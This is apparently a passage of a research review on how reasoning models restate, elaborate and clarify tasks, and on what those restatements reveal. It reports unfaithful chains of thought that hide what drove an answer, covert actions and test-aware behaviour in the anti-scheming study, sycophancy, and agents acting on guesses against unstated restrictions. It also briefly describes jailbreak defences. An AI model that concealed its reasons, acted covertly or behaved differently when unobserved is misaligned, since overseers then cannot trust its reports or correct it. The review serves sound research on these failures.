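Models can also pick up the habit by imitation. DeepSeek's R1, an early open reasoning model, was trained on written chains of thought before reinforcement learning, including some that an earlier model had generated and people had corrected. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn that R1's humanlike patterns may be due in large part to this data.

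### Finding restatements in reasoning traces

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's reasoning traces and distinguished four stages: defining the problem, making a first full attempt, reconsidering that attempt (often repeatedly) and settling on an answer. The first stage usually ends with a statement of the goal, such as "I need to find ...". GPT-4o then labelled 400 traces from four kinds of task, and the researchers checked its labels. The first stage was about the same length for every kind of task, although the total length of the reasoning varied greatly.

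In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. R1 copied out the question, restated the two amounts and the goal, and reached the right answer, 3. It then went back to the wording and considered whether "half that much" could mean half of the total. So R1 elaborates the problem both at the start and while checking its answer.

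In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked for categories without defining them in advance. They averaged a model's internal activity over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that, here, describes each sentence as a mix of a few recurring patterns. They then had a language model name each pattern based on sentences that matched it. The table lists the categories closest to restating the problem.

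| Model | Training | Closest categories |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitating R1 | Problem Restatement |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitating R1 | Restating the Question |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitating R1 | Problem Restatement |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating R1 | Problem Framing |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Articulating the Next Reasoning Goal |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning only | Listing Given Data |
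| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | Stating Given Information, Problem Decomposition |

Restating the question is most distinct in the models trained on R1's traces. The two models trained only by reinforcement learning mostly list the given facts, although the larger one's "Problem Decomposition" category includes summaries of the problem. This suggests that the familiar opening "Okay, so I need to figure out ..." comes more from imitation than from rewards for right answers. The evidence is limited because the method sorted each model's sentences into at most 15 categories, and some restatements may have been placed in categories with other names.

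Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect restatements, using the question and the first 32 words of the reasoning as input. GPT-4.1 supplied the training labels, and the classifier was right 91% of the time on examples it had not seen.

### Does the restatement do any work?

Hao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They put a restatement back into GSM8K traces that had led to wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models but did not improve for a base model without reasoning training. The gain across all problems would be smaller because the experiment used only failed attempts. One of their models failed on 38% of GSM8K, so a gain of 10 points on those problems would add less than 4 points overall.

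The base model's result suggests that a restatement does more than give the model a second reading of the question, since a second reading should help a base model too. Hao and colleagues propose that reasoning training teaches a model to use the restatement to refocus its attention on the problem.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested the importance of individual sentences by replacing them. They used 20 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B attempted ten hard mathematics problems, half of them ending in a right answer. For each sentence, the model continued 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, which let it write something else. The researchers kept only replacements with a clearly different meaning and compared the final answers:

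importance = D_KL( p(answer | replacement) ‖ p(answer | original) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when replacing the sentence leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. A high value means that the sentence affected the answers, but not necessarily for the better.

Among the common types of sentence, those that made a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence. Sentences that set up or rephrased the problem had moderate to high importance, but they made up only 2.4% of the total, or three or four per trace. When the researchers removed one, the model usually wrote something similar in its place. That left few different replacements to compare, so the estimate of their importance is imprecise. It also makes deleting a restatement a poor way to test how the model would do without one.

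One trace illustrates why planning can matter more. The problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the right answer, 19. The chance of a right answer had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at this one. The model had interpreted the question correctly from the start but needed a better method.

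### Mistakes near the beginning

A restatement that gets the task wrong might do lasting harm. In *Look Before You Leap*, misleading elaborations led gpt-3.5-turbo to wrong answers. Reasoning models can go back and check their earlier steps, but experiments suggest they often fail to recover from early mistakes.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, removed the sentences that gave the answer from summaries of correct solutions to competition problems. They placed each summary at the start of a new chain of thought, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the right answer by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

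These summaries were nearly complete solutions, so the drop shows how strongly a convincing wrong result can mislead a model, but it doesn't show what a faulty restatement would do. On a separate benchmark that began each problem with a flawed first attempt, accuracy fell by at most 11.4% across eight models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from each point. They tested one ordinary model and one small reasoning model. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% was already much less accurate than starting over. A fifth of a long response usually includes much more than a restatement of the question, so this experiment cannot show whether the model misread the question or chose a bad method.

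A misreading may be easier to correct than a bad calculation, because the original question stays in the context and the model can compare its restatement with it. Researchers could test this by changing a single fact in the restatement and letting the model continue from there, but none of these studies did.

### Correlations between restating and accuracy

Other results show only that restating the question is correlated with accuracy. In Hao and colleagues' GSM8K data, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 63.8% of the time when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. The researchers did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the gap may exist because the model restated easier problems more often.

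They also measured how much higher the model's per-token probability was for its full response than for the same response without the restatement. This gap was slightly larger for right answers (2.52, against 2.44 for wrong ones), but the figures are hard to interpret. The gap should be zero for responses with no restatement, about a quarter of the total, yet the published values vary too little to include that many zeros. The researchers also removed an average of 219 tokens per response, much more than a typical GSM8K problem contains, so they probably removed some of the reasoning too.

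A restatement also made the rest of the response more predictable, slightly more so when the answer was wrong. Hao and colleagues compare this effect to confirmation bias, since a restatement could make the model more confident in flawed reasoning.

The correlation is stronger for first attempts as a whole. Liao, Chen and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer competition problems after only its first attempt, then compared this answer with the one it gave after its full reasoning. The final answer was right about 40 percentage points less often when the early one was wrong. Hard problems make both answers worse, but the gap was still at least 33 points when the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty.

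### What prompting still adds

Repeating the prompt often helped models that answered directly, but it does much less when they reason in steps. When Leviathan and colleagues told models to think step by step, repetition significantly improved 5 of 28 results, worsened 1 and made no clear difference to the other 22. Their threshold for significance was lenient enough that chance alone would produce one or two changes in each direction. If a model already restates the question in its reasoning, a second copy in the prompt is largely redundant.

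Asking for more thorough reasoning also changes little. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tests several such prompts and reports results for the best one, which DeepSeek uses to get maximum effort from its V4 model. The table shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first with the standard prompt and then with this one. In the last column, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before each problem.

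| Model | Problem alone | Problem after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 70.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 73.8% | 67.0% → 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 73.9% | 64.0% → 61.8% |

Reasoning models may also follow instructions about their reasoning only loosely. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked two small models to use at most three short lines of reasoning on each of 60 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which has no special reasoning training, kept to three lines on 57 problems and usually wrote four or five tokens. Phi-4 Mini Reasoning never kept to the limit and typically wrote more than 900 tokens. An instruction to restate the problem in a particular way might have just as little effect on how a reasoning model proceeds.

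The request for brevity made Qwen less accurate but seemed to help Phi, mostly because more of Phi's responses finished within the token limit. Phi's average gain over three runs fell from 18.3 points with a 2,048-token limit to 6.7 with a 4,096-token limit. An instruction to elaborate could have the opposite effect by using up tokens the model needs to finish.

Interventions during the reasoning look more promising. Hao and colleagues reinserted the question partway through the model's reasoning, which improved results in most of their tests. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe how reasoning differed between models. Smaller Qwen3 models often repeated the same information, while the largest more reliably checked its approach against the conditions of the problem. Making the smaller models' reasoning more like the largest model's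 raised their accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, by 3.3% to 5.7%. Checking a solution against the problem's conditions is therefore more useful than repeating them.

### Irrelevant text still causes trouble

The Shakespeare extract lowered all three models' scores in the table, although it was unrelated to the problems. On GPQA, it cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% with and without it. The extract also shortened reasoning traces, mainly because the models checked less after first reaching an answer. Rodionov and colleagues read a sample of traces and found that the model dismissed the extract as irrelevant and moved on, so recognising a distractor is evidently not enough to cancel its effect.

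They then added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that models had produced with the extract in their context. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the extract stayed in context and to 71.8% when it was removed, close to its normal score of 72.7%. Removing the extract helped Qwen3.5-27B less. Its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the extract and to 69.3% without it.

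This fits the earlier results for System 2 Attention, in which a model did better after rewriting a prompt without its distracting parts. In the newer experiment, though, a program removed exactly the extract. A reasoning model that had to decide what to delete might also remove something it needed.

### How far the older gains carry over

Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so any gain from prompting GPT-4 to do so should mostly disappear. Their reasoning also covers alternative readings unprompted, as R1's did with "half that much", so an instruction to clarify the question adds less. If the wording supports two readings, a model still can't determine which one the user intended.

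The best evidence that asking reasoning models to rewrite a problem can help them is PIVOT's gains with Qwen3-8B and other small models, although these gains shrank when the models were allowed longer responses. The prompting experiments with larger models tested repetition or thoroughness, not elaboration, so it is still unknown whether an instruction to restate the problem helps the strongest current models. A good test would compare this instruction with the plain question and with a neutral instruction of similar length, using the same token limit and several runs of each.

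### Training models to elaborate or start again

Developers can also train models to elaborate on problems. Qi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a question rewriter. Hao and colleagues instead trained models on examples that restate the problem before reasoning, which improved results in most of their tests.

*Re²* trains a related skill, which is abandoning a bad start. Its training works as follows:

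1. The model writes several responses to a problem. A program cuts each one off at a random point in the first 80% of its length.
2. The model continues each unfinished response several times. Every continuation either gives an answer or chooses to start the problem again.
3. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Starting again earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from the beginning.
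4. The program compares continuations of the same unfinished response, using the advantage formula above, and makes the better ones more likely.

The program estimates the reward for starting again from continuations of the other unfinished responses. If *p* is the share that end in a right answer, *s* the share that start again and *R* the maximum number of rounds, the reward is

p · (1 − sᴿ) / (1 − s)

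For example, if 40% of attempts are right, 30% start again and there are at most two rounds, the reward is 0.4 × (1 − 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.52. Starting again is then worthwhile whenever the current attempt has less than a 52% chance of success.

Models started again in only 0.5% of cases before this training and in over 30% afterwards. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy improved more than with a standard reinforcement learning method that used the same amount of generated text. Starting again gives the model another draw from p(e|c), and so another chance to write a good elaboration. But *c* stays the same, so if the question is misleading, the new attempt has the same problem.

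## What can the person who set the task learn from an elaboration?

An elaboration can show someone what their request left out and how the model filled the gap, but only if the model mentions the gap. It is weaker evidence of why the model gave an answer or what it will do next. Models often leave out things that influenced their answers, and some describe a requirement correctly but then write software that doesn't meet it.

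### Three ways to handle a gap

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list. The request doesn't define a duplicate, so the model has three options.

- It can state an assumption: "I will treat entries with the same email address as duplicates." A user who knows that some couples share an address can object before running the program.
- It can fill the gap silently, by restating the task as removing every entry whose email address has already appeared. This reads like an accurate summary, and the user may not notice the new rule until customers are missing.
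- It can ask whether two people with the same address count as one customer. This costs the user a reply, but only this option gives the model information it didn't have.

In the notation used so far, the first two options change only the elaboration *e*, while the user's reply adds to the context *c*.

Models differ in how they tend to handle details that a task leaves out. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks as agents that could use tools and talk to a simulated user. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often filled gaps silently. If a model plans a trip on the unstated assumption that the traveller has a car, a traveller without one could book a room before discovering that the plan requires driving.

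Asking a model about its habits is a poor substitute for observing them. In the study, the models' descriptions matched their most common behaviour for only about half of the 23 habits.

### What models do with unstated requirements

Models often guess unstated requirements correctly without writing them out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

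Models succeeded on 70.7% of formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but on just 22.9% of requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%.

A model that correctly guessed an unstated requirement could also stop meeting it after an update. Large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. With the same prompts, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim after one update. Stating every requirement didn't fully solve this, because models followed each one less reliably as the list grew.

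A missing restriction is harder to notice than a missing goal. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks and ran the tasks with 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table gives average results.

| Information in the request | Completed the task | Followed the intended restrictions |
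|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An agent that isn't told the goal usually gets stuck, but one that isn't told the restrictions can finish the job while breaking them. Its elaboration might also look complete, since nothing in the request would suggest that a rule was missing. The low figure for following restrictions doesn't necessarily mean the agents had poor judgement, because the researchers had deliberately left those restrictions out of the request.

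Guessing is most dangerous when an action is hard to undo. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents maintenance tasks such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They varied how clearly the request identified the thing to change. When the request named it uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted did what the user intended and nothing more. When the request used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. Agents acted almost as often when the request put the task on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%).

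### What asking can recover

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking questions helps models solve 500 real software problems. GPT-4o shortened each problem report to leave out details needed for a fix, and also played a user who had the full report. When the prompt required models to ask questions, success rates rose by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

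*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains on 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs. Each agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The table shows how often the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

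Part of this gain probably came from learning technical details that the tests relied on, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. If a model guessed these wrongly, its software could fail the tests even if it did something useful. The strongest of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions, though it had helped to build the benchmark.

The agents in these experiments were told to ask questions. When agents decide for themselves, many either rarely ask or ask whether or not they need to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave agents a random mix of shortened and full reports, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows how often each model asked questions about the shortened reports, then about the full ones.

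| Model | Mild encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two apart without asking more needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged to, and Qwen never asked.

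Newer models still vary widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in another. They suspect that Codex made asking a more obvious option.

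### Asking the right question

A question helps only if it asks for missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models can identify what they need to ask, using problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, a model needs to ask how many she had at first. Models chose from a list of possible questions. The best scored over 90% on school mathematics but at most about 50% on logic and planning.

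A model that could solve the complete problem could not always identify the missing fact. On the logic problems, GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of every problem but chose the right question only 27.4% of the time. The standard for solving a problem was lenient, since a model can guess a true-or-false answer and some problems had several complete versions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

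Some questions waste the user's time because the agent could find the answer itself. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code before asking questions, and averaged about four per problem. Qwen 3 Coder averaged about six, often asked straight away, and gained only slightly more information.

An engineering experiment shows how hard it is to limit a model's questions to the useful ones. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written briefs into design problems and marked the details it had assumed. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When it could ask only about details it had marked as assumed, it no longer asked those 45 questions, but it lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some of its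 own stated assumptions. Users therefore have reason to check the assumptions in an elaboration themselves, without waiting for the model to ask about them.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes a practical test for when an agent should ask, which is to look for cases where plausible readings of a request lead to different behaviour. For the customer list, the agent could search for entries that share an email address but have different names. If it finds some, it should ask, because its definition of a duplicate determines whether the clean-up removes real customers. If it finds none, the question matters much less for a one-off clean-up.

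Developers can also train agents to ask clarifying questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026) describes a tool that points out missing or conflicting requirements while someone is still writing a request, but leaves the wording to them.

None of this helps much if a gap is invisible to the agent. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if users had answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task:

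estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the agent's success rate with complete information. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and follows the restrictions. The estimate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The estimate assumes that users would supply everything missing, so real gains would probably be smaller.

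### Expanded prompts in image generators

An elaboration can determine much of what an image generator produces. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, used a language model to add detail to short prompts before generating the picture. If someone asks for "a doctor at work", the expanded prompt may specify the doctor's age and sex, the room and the style of the picture. Adding these details isn't a mistake, since any picture would have to include them in some form, but the user didn't choose them.

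Developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API received the rewritten prompt along with the image, so they could see which details the rewrite had added and change them. Someone who sees only the image can't tell whether an unwanted detail came from the rewritten prompt or from the image generator.

Users may want a model to expand their task description. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which rewriting users' instructions to account for missing details improved a language model's responses. But even if responses improve on average, some may still rely on a guess that is wrong for a particular user.

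### Can a restatement reveal a misunderstanding?

Deng and colleagues proposed that rephrasing, besides improving answers, lets people see how a model understands a question. GPT-4's misreadings of "even month" included calling February odd because its number of days varies, which a reader could not tell from the answer "No" alone. A rephrased question can reveal such a misreading in one sentence, which is easier to check than a long solution. Deng and colleagues also recommended that both people and language models review test questions for this kind of ambiguity.

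Reading the elaboration is most useful in a two-step design, where the user can correct it before the model answers. If the original question stays in the context, the answer may still depend on it in ways the elaboration doesn't show. Even when the model receives only the elaboration, the user can see the wording but not how the model interpreted it.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an elaboration can restate every fact correctly and still leave out the reason for the answer.

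Turpin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's solved examples so that the right answer was always A. Models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

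Reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are no longer current, and the hints were often unnecessary for solving the problem. Reasoning may be harder to hide when a model must write out intermediate results to reach the answer.

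If an elaboration gives the wrong date or leaves out a condition, the user can see the mistake and treat it as a warning. But users should not treat a correct elaboration as a full account of what produced the answer, because something else in the context may still determine it.

### Stating a task and carrying it out

A model can also describe a task correctly and then fail to do it, because the description takes only a few accurate sentences while the task depends on every later step. Training can improve one without improving the other. For example, a model may have learned to describe what users want while being rewarded for actions that merely passed a test.

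SWE-Clar measured both abilities. After the conversation with the client, Li, Wang and colleagues started two runs from the same point. In one, the agent built the software, and in the other it answered 512 questions about the requirements across the 100 tasks. The software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, when the agent had explained a requirement correctly, and still passed 34% to 68% of the time when the agent's answer was wrong.

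So a correct explanation is good evidence that the software will meet a requirement, but not proof. Depending on the model, 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but failing software. Ordinary programming errors could explain these failures, so they don't show that the agent was pursuing some other aim. For the customer list, the model might correctly state that it must keep both members of a couple who share an address, and still write a program that deletes one of them. The person could find this error by running the program on such a couple, but not by rereading the restatement, which is correct.

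### Stating the user's intention

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried using elaboration to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model first states the essential intention behind the request, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. A second prompt then tells it to respond in line with its safety policy. The first step should reveal, for example, when a story about a fictional chemist is really a request for instructions.

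The method lowered the success rate of attacks by almost 50% on average, and the researchers report that the models remained generally helpful. But the second prompt also reminds the model of its policy, so the gain doesn't come only from stating the intention. General helpfulness is also a weak measure of how often models wrongly refuse requests. Wrong refusals are most likely when a harmless question sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and most ordinary requests don't sound dangerous.

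### Recalling a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant safety rules in its chain of thought. The training has two main stages:

1. A model receives prompts together with the relevant rules and writes reasoning that refers to them. A second model grades the results. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the best examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself.
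2. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules rewards responses that follow them.

In OpenAI's main example, a user uses a simple code to hide a request for help with untraceable payments. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule about helping with illegal activity, and refuses.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests. This is unusual because stricter training often makes models refuse more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in general reasoning ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recalling the rules.

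OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, later applied the method to covert actions, such as withholding information. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), training o3 to reason about rules against covert actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this partly explained the reduction. A model that cites the right rule during a test may therefore behave differently when it sees no sign that it is being tested.

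### Turning a claim into a question

System 2 Attention reduced flattery by removing the user's opinion from the prompt. A milder approach is to rewrite the opinion as a question, so that "I'm sure this business plan will work" becomes "Will this business plan work?"

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave models similar content as a question or as a statement, and varied how certain the user sounded. Models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found a stronger effect for first-person opinions than for third-person ones. In *Ask Don't Tell*, having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not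 to be sycophantic.

Unlike the two safety methods, this one gives the model no new reason to refuse a request. Its likely drawback, as with System 2 Attention, is losing useful information from the user. The rewrite also has to remove the pressure to agree, and adding a question mark isn't enough. "This is a good paper, right?" still invites agreement, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how such phrasing affects 106 models.

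### Agreement between rephrasings as a measure of confidence

Several elaborations of the same task might show how confident a model is in its answer, which a single elaboration doesn't. In *Just rephrase it!* (2024), Yang, Chen and Pitas had a model write ten versions of a multiple-choice question and answer each one. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the ten answers as the confidence. If seven versions led to "saliva" and three to "stomach enzymes", the model would answer "saliva" with 70% confidence. This method doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

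They explain the method with a simple model of a choice between two answers, A and B. Let *s* measure how strongly the model favours A, and let each rewording add random noise *ε*. The model chooses A whenever *s* + *ε* is positive. If *ε* follows a standard logistic distribution, then

P(s + ε > 0) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The right-hand side is also the probability that the model would assign to A. The share of rephrasings that lead to A therefore estimates the model's hidden confidence in A, and isn't an independent check on whether A is true.

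The table compares this method with the model's internal probabilities, using Mistral-7B, a small open model, on hard school science questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
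|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probabilities, original question | 74.2% | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Agreement across ten expanded questions | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |

Rephrasing made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones but produced more wrong answers. The same trade-off appeared across three models and three sets of questions, where agreement had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons but the better Brier score in only two. These comparisons slightly favour rephrasing, because the researchers picked one of four rephrasing styles for each case.

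Some of the accuracy was probably lost because some expansions changed the question's meaning. One question asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The expanded version asked which organ or region starts these changes "through enzyme secretion", although two of the wrong options were enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. Yang and colleagues also suggest that some rephrasings destroyed a question's meaning.

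A user could avoid much of this drawback by keeping the answer to the original question and treating disagreement among the answers to the rephrasings only as a warning. Agreement is less informative, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version. This may be a bigger problem for reasoning models, since Qwen3's wrong answers matched more often when it reasoned at length.
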